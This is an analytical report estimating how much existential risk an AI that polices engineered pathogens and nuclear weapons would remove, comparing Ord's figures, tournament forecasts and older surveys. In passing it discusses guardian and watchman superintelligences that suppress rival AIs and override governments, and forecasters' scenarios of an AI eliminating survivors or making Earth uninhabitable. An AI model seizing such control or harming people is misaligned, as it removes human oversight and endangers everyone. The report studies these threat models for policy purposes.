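# What fraction of existential risk a short list of policed technologies would remove

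## What is a short list of policed technologies, and what would it protect against?

Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Researchers worry most about dangers from human activity: nuclear war, pandemics from engineered pathogens, and artificial intelligence (AI) that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. One proposal is to have a very capable AI protect humanity. In the modest form of this proposal, the AI would block a few named technologies, chiefly engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, and would otherwise leave people alone. How much protection this would give depends on how much of the total risk comes from the technologies on the list.

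### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

In *The precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) distinguishes three ways humanity could lose its potential. The first is extinction. The second is an unrecoverable collapse, in which humans survive without civilisation and have no prospect of rebuilding it. The third is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form, with little or no value, and nobody can get out of it.

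Permanence therefore matters more than the death toll. A war that ruined every industrial country would fall outside the definition if the survivors' descendants rebuilt. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why extinction alone is a poor test. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the worry can only be about premature extinction. And if humanity's descendants evolved into a new species with the same capacity for thought and feeling, *Homo sapiens* would disappear without any catastrophe. Her examples of catastrophes short of extinction include a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population living at subsistence level permanently, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world.

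Greaves also points out that on the day after such a takeover, nobody could be certain it would last. Anyone who estimates the risk from collapse or dystopia is guessing both how likely the disaster is and how likely the world is to recover from it.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, asked subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, questions that could eventually be settled. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, one of the organisers explained that they split the topic into extinction, defined as a fall of the human population below 5,000, and global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

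Neither measure matches Ord's concept. A pandemic that killed 15% of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but humanity might well recover. A permanent worldwide tyranny could arrive with few deaths, and both measures would miss it. The estimates also differ considerably between the two measures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction.

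### Where the idea of a protective AI comes from

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed building a machine somewhat more intelligent than people to keep the planet under control while humanity worked out how to create far more intelligent machines safely. The machine's built-in goals would include handing over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

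Goertzel argues that halting technological progress is impractical, that technology lets small groups do ever more damage with ever fewer resources, and that people are losing the ability to monitor it. He adds that a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good future by itself, and that a permanent brake on new technology would be undesirable.

Goertzel called the system "powerful yet limited", but its limits barely restricted which dangers it could act on. The nanny would be strongly inhibited from rewriting its goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence and doing things that a strong majority of people would oppose. Its mandate was otherwise very broad. It was to prevent any technology that threatened its other goals, which included helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. A protective AI has a broad mandate if it may act against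 any existential risk, named beforehand or not, and a limited mandate if it may block only the technologies on a fixed list. Goertzel's premises, if they are sound, favour a broad mandate, because a technology that lets a small group do enormous damage is just as dangerous when nobody has thought to list it.

Nick Bostrom drew a similar contrast in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which considers whether some future invention might devastate civilisation by default. He argued that general protection would require far stronger global governance and a far greater capacity for preventive policing, which means stopping individuals and small groups before they carry out acts of mass destruction. More targeted measures, in his view, would give partial protection against a limited set of dangers. Bostrom had states and international institutions in mind more than an AI guardian, and he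 declined to judge whether the gains would outweigh the danger of oppression.

His argument also suggests a different limit on a protector, based on the severity of the harm. It supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and to resolve international conflicts that would otherwise devastate civilisation. Such a protector could act against a weapon nobody had foreseen, but would still have no authority over ordinary life.

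Other proposals lie along this range. Some writers use "guardian AI" to mean a superintelligence that would predict and eliminate every existential risk before it arises. Near the opposite end is the "gatekeeper" from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises it as a superintelligence that interferes only as much as it must to prevent the creation of another one. The gatekeeper's list has a single item, but in Conn's summary technological progress stops permanently as a result, so even a short list can be very restrictive.

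Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, made a more recent case for a narrow role in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025). The name of this artificial superintelligence (ASI) comes from political theory, where a night-watchman state is a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and keeps its monopoly on force. The ASI Neyman proposes would stop countries from invading one another, stop large-scale bioterrorism, and stop anyone from building a comparably powerful AI that might undo its work.

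The essay then says the watchman should also prevent premature claims to outer space, extortion in negotiations, and "other kinds of lock-in", such as authoritarian rule that AI makes permanent. That last duty is nearly as open-ended as anything in Goertzel. Each addition addresses a way the world could go badly wrong under an AI that merely kept the peace, so any fixed list will come under the same pressure to grow.

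### Why people want the mandate to be limited

An AI that could overrule governments would create something close to what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A limited mandate restricts what that agency may decide. Neyman thinks that the United States and China could agree on a watchman partly for this reason, and that its small role would leave larger questions, such as how to divide the resources of space, to a wiser and safer time. However, the limited mandate reduces the watchman's authority much more than the capability it needs, because Neyman's watchman must remain by far the most capable AI in the world to do even its few jobs.

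The other obvious attraction of a short list is freedom. Goertzel called his own proposal odious but defended it as an unpleasant necessity, like government. Bostrom warns that a world government captured by a pernicious ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. A fixed list lets people know in advance what they may not do, and it leaves fewer places where an AI's mistaken idea of the good can do harm.

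People disagree about whether a limited mandate is also easier to specify. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* argues for giving an AI orders of limited scope, each of which it can complete with bounded effort, and letting it ask its users when an order is unclear. An order to block two technologies seems similarly limited in scope, but it has no point of completion, and an AI could always make a pandemic slightly less likely by taking slightly more control.

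According to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly AI, which is nearly the opposite of Goertzel's view. Their objection seems strongest against a nanny with orders to end disease and scarcity. Part of it doesn't apply to a nanny with a list of two items, since nobody has to tell the AI what a good life is. The AI would still have to understand which sacrifices people would consider unacceptable, even to stop a pandemic.

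### Which dangers fit on a list

A danger fits on the list if someone can describe in advance what to block. Nuclear weapons fit well because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and Bostrom points out that both are very difficult and expensive to produce. Engineered pathogens are easier to hide, but someone still has to make the organism. The default list therefore covers engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and all other existential risk counts as unlisted.

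A longer list could cover some of the risks that a short list leaves out. Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, notes that Ord's category of "other" human-made risks includes nanotechnology, radical scientific experiments, microbes from other planets, hostile aliens and dystopias. Lawmakers could draft a ban on the first two, but they couldn't draft one for Ord's separate category of unforeseen risks, because nobody knows what it should mention.

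Other known dangers don't come from a single device or substance. Bostrom describes cases in which a great many people each do something slightly harmful, for ordinary reasons such as money or convenience, and the combined harm devastates civilisation. His example is a version of global warming several times worse than the real one. Value erosion, the gradual loss of what makes life worthwhile because competition rewards those who give it up, is similarly diffuse. A commenter on Neyman's essay suggested that a watchman that kept the peace might not prevent gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over their future, though peace could ease the economic pressure that drives it.

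A ban could include AI, but it is less clear what the ban would protect against. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose to halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. Aird counts five things that "unaligned AI" might mean in Ord's estimates. An AI might not try to do what its operators want. It might try, and make a catastrophic mistake. It might faithfully serve a malicious operator. It might pursue what humanity believes it values, when on reflection humanity would want something else. Or it might have no goals of its own and still do damage as a side effect, for instance by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers. A ban on AI that nobody can control would address the first case and perhaps the second, but it would allow an AI that obeys a malicious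 operator.

AI also adds to the hazards already on the list. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence confers, and the lower barriers to dangerous technologies, whether or not any machine escapes control. If a terrorist group uses an AI to design a virus and the protective AI blocks the virus, the list has protected against that risk, so an estimate should count it under pandemics. Counting it under AI would understate how much risk the list removes.

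Finally, the guard is itself an AI. If its makers get its goals wrong, it becomes a source of the risk it was meant to reduce. Even with the right goals, it may have to suppress rival AIs to keep doing its job, as both the gatekeeper and the night watchman do. A list that names two technologies may therefore have to cover rival AIs as well.

### The question as a fraction

The value of the list can be put as a single number, the share removed:

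share removed = (total risk before − total risk after) ÷ total risk before

In a hypothetical example, if the chance of an existential catastrophe is 10% and blocking the listed hazards lowers it to 7%, the share of risk removed is 30%. A pessimist who thinks blocking them would lower the risk from 50% to 35% gets the same share. People can therefore disagree widely about the total risk and still agree on the share the list would remove. The formula compares total risk before and after blocking the listed hazards, rather than adding up the risk from each, because people saved from a pandemic remain exposed to every other hazard.

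The answer depends on what counts as a loss. Bostrom set his threshold well below existential catastrophe, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He reasoned that disasters of that size would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to much stronger government. The list covers a larger share of the risk under this low threshold, since nuclear war and pandemics can kill a large part of humanity without ending its prospects. It covers a smaller share if unrecoverable dystopia also counts, because a dystopia can come about without a bomb or a virus.

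The fraction of risk removed also depends on the period. Ord's estimates cover the next hundred years, while Goertzel wanted his AI nanny in place for up to two hundred. Nuclear weapons already exist, but a longer period gives technologies that nobody has foreseen more time to arrive. A calculation for only the next ten years would probably overstate the fraction the list would remove over a longer period.

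The hardest choice is what kind of world to assume. A protective AI can do its job only if somebody has built at least one very capable AI that does what its makers intended. Estimates of existential risk mostly allow for the possibility that nobody ever will. If somebody has, some of the risk from misaligned AI is gone before the list blocks anything, and the listed hazards make up a larger share of the remaining risk. Neyman expects the risk from these hazards to grow in absolute terms as well. If many people have access to powerful AI, small groups could commit major acts of bioterrorism. If only one country has it, a rival that fears permanent defeat might start a nuclear war.

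## What do published estimates say about each source of existential risk?

Calculating the share of existential risk removed requires estimates of many hazards from the same people, using the same definition and end date. Few such sets exist. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* noted in 2020 that no other source covered nearly as many hazards as Ord's book, and that the closest was an informal survey from 2008. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published that survey of people at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has since added forecasts from superforecasters and experts.

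The last column of the table divides the combined risk from engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons by the total risk that each source gave.

| Source and outcome | By | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear weapons | AI | Stated total | Listed hazards as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 2120 | 3.3% | 0.1% | 10% | 17% | 21% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 2100 | 0.01% | 0.074% | 0.38% | 1% | 8% |
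| Domain experts, extinction | 2100 | 1% | 0.55% | 3% | 6% | 26% |
| 2008 survey, extinction | 2100 | 2% | 1% | 5% | 19% | 16% |
| Superforecasters, global catastrophe | 2100 | 0.8% | 4% | 2.13% | 9.05% | 53% |
| Domain experts, global catastrophe | 2100 | 3% | 8% | 12% | 20% | 55% |

By this simple measure, the list covers between 8% and 26% of the risk of extinction or existential catastrophe and just over half of the risk of a global catastrophe.

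### Ord's table

Ord's figures are his own best guesses. He put the risk at 1 in 10 for misaligned AI, 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers, and 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers, such as nanotechnology and dystopias. He estimated 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. He put natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000, and all other natural disasters together at the same figure. His total was 1 in 6.

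Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war add up to 3.4%. All of his entries add up to about 19%, so the list makes up 18% of that sum. It makes up 21% of his stated total, which is lower than the sum because he rounded it and because humanity can lose its potential only once. Engineered pandemics account for 97% of the list's risk. On these estimates, a protective AI that policed pathogens but ignored nuclear weapons would reduce the share of risk removed by only half a percentage point.

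*Book Review*, a review of *The precipice*, explains the reasoning behind the main estimates. Ord thinks a nuclear war could kill most people but is very unlikely to kill everyone, because the worst of the nuclear winter would probably miss tropical islands and places like Australia and New Zealand. He also expects that survivors could rebuild, because ruined cities would contain plenty of metal that is easier to reuse than ore is to smelt, and knowledge of how things once worked would remain scattered across the world.

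Ord reasoned that the risk from natural hazards in any one century must be small, because humans have survived them for more than 100,000 years. New technologies have no such record, so for AI he started from an overall impression and adjusted it for the evidence, whereas a sceptic would start near zero and wait for strong evidence before going higher. He adopted the expert community's rough view that AI had an even chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. His estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from AI therefore implies a risk of about 1 in 5 if such AI arrives.

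The reviewer thought the part on pandemics felt rushed, and that there were too many unknowns for Ord to be comfortable with the precise, low figures he gave for other hazards. The list's share of the risk in his table therefore depends almost entirely on one of his less certain entries. Ord warned that any of the figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

His estimates also assume that humanity will recognise these dangers and take serious steps against them. If it carried on as usual, he thinks the total risk would be about twice as high. The table's figures therefore already reflect some protective effort. If that effort would reduce some risks much more than others, the list's share of the total would be different without it.

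Extending the list to ban everything in Ord's "other" category would bring its coverage to 29% of his summed risk. That is an upper limit, because nobody could really ban the dystopias and hostile aliens in that category. Most of the remaining risk comes from misaligned AI and dangers that nobody has foreseen.

### How the tournament produced its forecasts

The tournament, known as XPT, had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the superforecasters had earned the label in a 2015 study or had come near the top of later short-range tournaments. The organisers found experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, so people who already worried about these dangers were more likely to take part as experts.

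Participants made individual forecasts and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, read one another's arguments and revised their forecasts. The organisers usually report the median forecast from the final stage.

Nobody will know for decades whether a forecast for 2100 was right, so the organisers could not reward accuracy directly. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring instead, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with them. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and whoever predicted this best got the highest score. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments. Even so, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that participants' beliefs hardly converged after months of debate.

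The organisers treated the worst pandemics separately because their funders feared that discussing how a pathogen might kill a large part of humanity could produce dangerous information. Participants answered the questions on these pandemics in surveys before and after the tournament, without discussing them or giving reasons. The pathogen figures in the table come from the later survey, which 73 superforecasters and only seven biorisk experts completed.

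The nuclear questions stayed in the main tournament. They covered any use of nuclear weapons, including by terrorists, so they were slightly broader than nuclear war. That scope suits this report because a protective AI that policed nuclear weapons would presumably stop terrorists too.

### Why the list covers more catastrophe than extinction

Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would cause a global catastrophe by 2100, and a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would. These two listed hazards make up 53% of the total catastrophe risk of 9.05%. For extinction, they gave 0.074% for nuclear weapons and 0.01% for an engineered pathogen, which together make up 8% of the total extinction risk of 1%.

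Superforecasters seem to think that an AI catastrophe is much more likely to end in extinction than a nuclear or engineered-pathogen catastrophe. Dividing their median estimate for extinction from AI (0.38%) by their median for an AI catastrophe (2.13%) suggests that about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction. The same division gives about one in 54 for nuclear weapons and one in 80 for engineered pathogens. These ratios are only a rough guide to what any individual believes, but the differences between them are large.

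The participants' arguments help explain these estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters noted a nuclear war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would have much reason to target the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. An AI, however, might remain a danger to the survivors. In Hadshar's summary, some teams imagined it deliberately eliminating people as a threat, or changing the temperature or atmosphere for its own purposes and making Earth uninhabitable for people. Others replied that an AI would gain nothing by hunting down people in remote places who could not threaten it.

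Respondents to the 2008 survey treated AI as even more of an all-or-nothing danger. Their median estimate was 5% both for superintelligent AI killing a billion people and for it causing extinction.

Neither of the tournament's measures covers unrecoverable collapse separately, and including it could change the list's share of the risk. If, hypothetically, 5% of global catastrophes short of extinction led to permanent collapse, whatever their cause, the superforecasters' figures would imply a risk of 0.32% from the listed hazards, up from 0.08%, and a total risk of 1.4%, up from 1%. The list's share would rise from 8% to 23%.

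So a superforecaster who was only slightly pessimistic about recovery would get a share close to Ord's, though with a much lower total. Counting dystopias would lower the share again.

Natural pandemics also matter more under the lower threshold. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that a natural pathogen would cause a global catastrophe, slightly more than for an engineered one. A ban on making dangerous organisms would not stop natural outbreaks. If the protective AI could stop them too, the share of catastrophe risk it removes would rise from 53% to 64%. The share of extinction risk it removes would barely change, because superforecasters put the chance of extinction from a natural pathogen at only 0.0018%.

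### Engineered pathogens are the main disagreement

In the table, the expert figures for AI come from about 30 AI experts, those for nuclear weapons from 13 nuclear experts, and those for pathogens from the seven biorisk experts. The totals are medians across domain experts.

For global catastrophe, the experts' total is more than twice the superforecasters', but the list's share of each total is nearly the same, at 55% and 53%. For extinction, the list's share differs widely between the two groups. Nuclear weapons account for little of that difference, at 7% of the superforecasters' total and 9% of the experts'. Engineered pathogens make up 1% of the superforecasters' total and 17% of the experts'.

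Ord's estimate for nuclear war, 0.1%, is close to the superforecasters' 0.074%, even though he defines existential risk more broadly. But his estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times theirs.

Superforecasters and biorisk experts disagree far more about whether an engineered pathogen will cause human extinction than about whether one will cause a terrible pandemic. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and biorisk experts gave about 10%. For the death of more than 10% of humanity, the figures were 0.8% and 3%. For extinction, they were 0.01% and 1%, a hundredfold difference.

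It is hard to find out why the experts gave an estimate of 1%, because nobody wrote down their reasons for the two most severe outcomes. The estimate is more puzzling because their median forecast was that neither states nor anyone else would carry out a bioweapon attack that killed more than 100,000 people by 2050. Williams suggests that they may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen, or may not have connected their overall estimates with their forecasts of particular events.

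The superforecasters' answer was not very stable either. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen fell about tenfold between the first survey and the second. If it had stayed near 0.1%, the list's share of extinction risk would have been about 17%, roughly double the share under the lower estimate.

Seven people is a very small sample, and eight of the 14 biorisk experts who started the tournament were graduate students, so the 26% should be treated with caution. That doesn't mean the superforecasters are right, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

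People who accept different estimates can therefore value the same list for different reasons. In Ord's table, almost all of the list's risk is biological. The superforecasters' estimates put 88% of the list's extinction risk and 83% of its catastrophe risk on nuclear weapons. In the experts' estimates, about two-thirds of the list's extinction risk is biological, but most of its catastrophe risk is nuclear. If negotiators could get agreement to police only one of the two technologies, they would remove more risk by choosing pathogens under Ord's estimates, but nuclear weapons under the superforecasters'.

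### Medians do not add up

Adding medians for separate hazards can mislead. Suppose three forecasters each see a 3% risk of extinction, but each puts all of it on a different hazard. The median for every hazard is zero, although all three put the total at 3%.

The tournament's organisers avoided part of this problem by asking for the total as a separate question. The superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural disasters add up to 0.47%, less than half of their 1% estimate for the total. The gap could be risk from sources the organisers did not ask about, or it could result from adding medians. The list's share of the 0.47% is 18%, the same as in Ord's table.

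For catastrophe, by contrast, the experts' median estimates for AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens add up to 23%, more than the 20% they gave for all causes combined. The sum can exceed the total because different experts answered for different hazards, and because a world that suffers two catastrophes counts only once in the total.

Calculating each forecaster's own share and taking the median would be better. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so individual shares might vary much less than individual totals.

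The AI figures may also include some risk that the list would block, since teams named bioweapons and nuclear weapons among the ways an AI might kill people. A simple share can't correct for this overlap.

### How the share changes with the end date

The superforecasters also made forecasts for 2030 and 2050, though not for the worst pandemics. Nuclear weapons made up 59% of their estimate of total catastrophe risk up to 2030, 48% up to 2050 and 44% up to 2100, while AI made up 1%, 19% and 24%. They thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but only about a fifth as likely by 2100.

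These numbers reflect what people expected of AI in 2022, and faster progress would make the list's share smaller. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour fully and cheaply would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1%. They had earlier given 0.225% for extinction caused by AI. Hadshar treats this as a more than fourfold rise, but the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, did not specify a cause, so some people may have included other dangers.

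### Older and newer surveys

Aird (2020) collected the results of the 2008 survey in a database of risk estimates. The median respondent gave a 19% chance of human extinction before 2100. The medians for particular causes were 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 2% for the biggest engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear wars. The engineered pandemic and nuclear wars together come to 3%, which is 16% of the total risk.

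This is close to the 21% from Ord's table, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Aird warns that many people who made such estimates had seen one another's numbers or had talked at length.

The nanotechnology estimates suggest that a fixed list could become outdated. In 2008, these respondents rated nanotechnology weapons as great a risk as AI, and a greater one than pandemics and nuclear wars combined. A list that included nanotechnology weapons would have covered 42% of the total. In 2020, Ord grouped nanotechnology with several other dangers and gave the whole group 2%. An AI with a list from 2008 might now be watching closely for something that few people regard as a leading threat.

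In a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, also in Aird's database, Pamlin and Armstrong estimated the chance that civilisation would collapse without recovering, or that all human life would end, within a hundred years. They gave 0.005% for nuclear war, at most 0.01% for synthetic biology, and 0 to 10% for AI. The listed hazards' share of the total therefore depends heavily on the AI figure. At 10%, AI alone carries more than five hundred times the risk of the listed hazards together. At 0, AI adds no risk, and the listed hazards are comparable with climate change and nanotechnology, which got 0.01% each.

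More recent sources add little. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the tournament's results in a journal, but the forecasts date from 2022. In February 2026, leaders and researchers who were about to attend a summit on existential security estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

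The respondents had chosen to work on existential risk, so a high figure is not surprising. They also understood the question differently. One put the chance of extinction alone below 10% and thought a future in which humans had lost power might not be bad. Others would not have counted a loss of power as disempowerment if human values still shaped the future.

The organisers did not ask them to divide the total among hazards, so we can't calculate the list's share from their answers. If they all agreed with Ord about pandemics and nuclear war, the list would cover about 14% of a 25% risk. Many were apparently worried about something else, since 43 of the 59 wanted more effort to go into stopping people from using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. The places where they thought extra effort would help most may not be where they thought most of the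 risk lies, but a ban on engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons would do little to prevent that kind of takeover.

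## How far can the estimates be trusted?

All of these estimates are judgements, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* describes attempts to quantify the risk as speculative. It adds that the risk is hard to model because it tends to arise where complex social, environmental and economic systems interact.

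Even good data on smaller disasters are a limited guide to extinction risk. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, discusses a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths follows a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data stop about seven orders of magnitude short of extinction, and a very slight downward curve in the trend could make the probability a thousand times lower.

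The share of risk removed doesn't require such accurate estimates, because an error that inflates every hazard's estimate by the same factor roughly cancels out. A reason to doubt the estimates therefore matters much more to the share if it affects some hazards more than others.

### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and that both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters still failed to beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

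Scores on questions like these show little about how well someone forecasts extinction. If an event with a true chance of 1% doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 1% scores nearly the same as one who said 0.01%. The superforecasters and biorisk experts differ by the same factor of 100 over engineered pathogens.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three tests of language models, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

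An error in the estimate for AI alone would change the list's share of extinction risk. If faster progress led the superforecasters to double their estimate of extinction from AI, and nothing else changed, the share would fall from 8% to 6%. But a forecaster who was wrong about a mathematics competition could still be right about extinction. Short-run accuracy wasn't associated with any particular view of long-run risk, so the results so far give no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 8% or the experts' 26%.

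More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check yet

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, partly because good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. The idea is that anyone who expects the others to study the evidence carefully can best predict their answers by doing the same.

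*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment that compared reciprocal scoring with ordinary scoring and with just asking people what they thought. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate answers than just asking. It did slightly worse than ordinary scoring, but the difference could be due to chance, and people spent as much time and consulted as many sources under either system. According to the review, the set-up differed somewhat from true reciprocal scoring, and nobody knows whether the result carries over to forecasts for 2100.

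In the tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar reports that the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, just five people, gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, so their higher scores may not be a good reason to trust their lower numbers. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. That could explain the gap between the groups, but not why the better scorers within each group also gave lower figures.

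The 2025 article by Karger and colleagues suggests another explanation. It reports that the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' forecasts of AI risk. Someone who holds an unusual opinion and assumes that others share it will score badly even if the opinion is right.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the forecasters who scored better gave lower estimates for every source of risk. At least part of the difference would therefore cancel when the risk from the listed technologies is divided by the total risk.

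### Percentages and odds

The wording of a question can change the answers enormously. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median answers were 5% for extinction and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

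According to titotal, the most likely explanation is anchoring, in which uncertain people tend to stay close to whatever number they have in mind. Odds make people think of lotteries, while everyday percentages rarely go below 1%. Commenters on the institute's announcement wondered whether the experts' figures have the same problem. An institute employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on experts, who mostly had considered views already, and on superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that even a thousandfold drop would change the estimates massively.

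The proportions changed much less than the estimates themselves. When people answered in odds instead of percentages, the estimates for AI risk and total risk both fell by a factor of more than half a million, while AI's share of the total rose from 40% to 50%.

The tournament's own forecasts show a similar pattern. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted them to annual risks and left out answers of zero. The forecast at the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the one at the 5th for AI, and 5,760 times for nuclear weapons. With so much spread, the choice of average matters. For AI, the ordinary mean is 22 times the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high answers. But nuclear risk is between 10% and 17% of AI risk whether one uses the ordinary mean, the geometric mean or the median.

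Ratios therefore seem steadier than the estimates behind them. They could still be wrong, since people can be consistently mistaken about which hazard is worse. Grilo's data also leave out engineered pathogens.

### The optimizer's curse

Ranking hazards introduces another error, known as the optimizer's curse. If several hazards are about equally dangerous and a researcher's estimates of them are very rough, the hazard that ranks highest will probably be one whose danger the researcher has overestimated.

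*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) uses a simulation to show how large the effect could be. The simulation creates 100 imaginary threats, most of them very unlikely to cause extinction and a few of them more dangerous. It produces an estimate for each threat by multiplying the true probability by a random error, so that about two-thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. It then picks the threat with the highest estimate. Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate for that threat was a factor of 60,000.

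The size of the overestimate depends heavily on the assumptions. With ten threats, about as many as Ord listed, it fell to a factor of around 1,000. Reducing the typical error from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10 made the overestimate roughly a hundred times smaller.

A commenter, dan.pandori, objected that the simulation's parameters fully explained its result, because the true dangers differed by only about a hundredfold while the errors ranged over eight orders of magnitude. In reply, titotal tried more varied dangers and smaller errors, and the median overestimate was still more than 100 times.

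Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model excludes very dangerous threats by assumption and ignores how people revise their estimates as evidence comes in. He has a point about the first, since under the default settings any given threat has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a true probability above 1%. The simulation shows how much noise could inflate an estimate, but it can't show that anyone has inflated the risk from AI or engineered pandemics.

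The curse also affects hazards more when the evidence about them is weaker. In a second simulation, titotal gave half the threats smaller errors, to represent dangers with better evidence. The top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-grounded one, but was really only about a quarter as dangerous. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, so an adjustment on this scale could reverse their order.

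If AI were the only inflated entry in Ord's table, the list would cover more of the risk than it seems to. Cutting his estimate for AI a hundredfold would raise the list's share of his summed risk from 18% to 38%. But engineered pandemics, which make up nearly all of the list's risk in his table, are speculative too. If we also cut engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and other human-made dangers a hundredfold, the share would be 26%, and three-quarters of the list's risk would come from nuclear war.

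### Who gives the estimates

If the curse determined the top hazards at random, different groups should rank different hazards highest, but AI, pandemics and nuclear war keep ranking highest. In titotal's view, this is because the researchers influenced one another, so an early overestimate could have spread. Jack_S disagreed, arguing that several people had independently identified AI as a danger, often long before anyone ranked the risks, and that most who came to agree were persuaded by the arguments.

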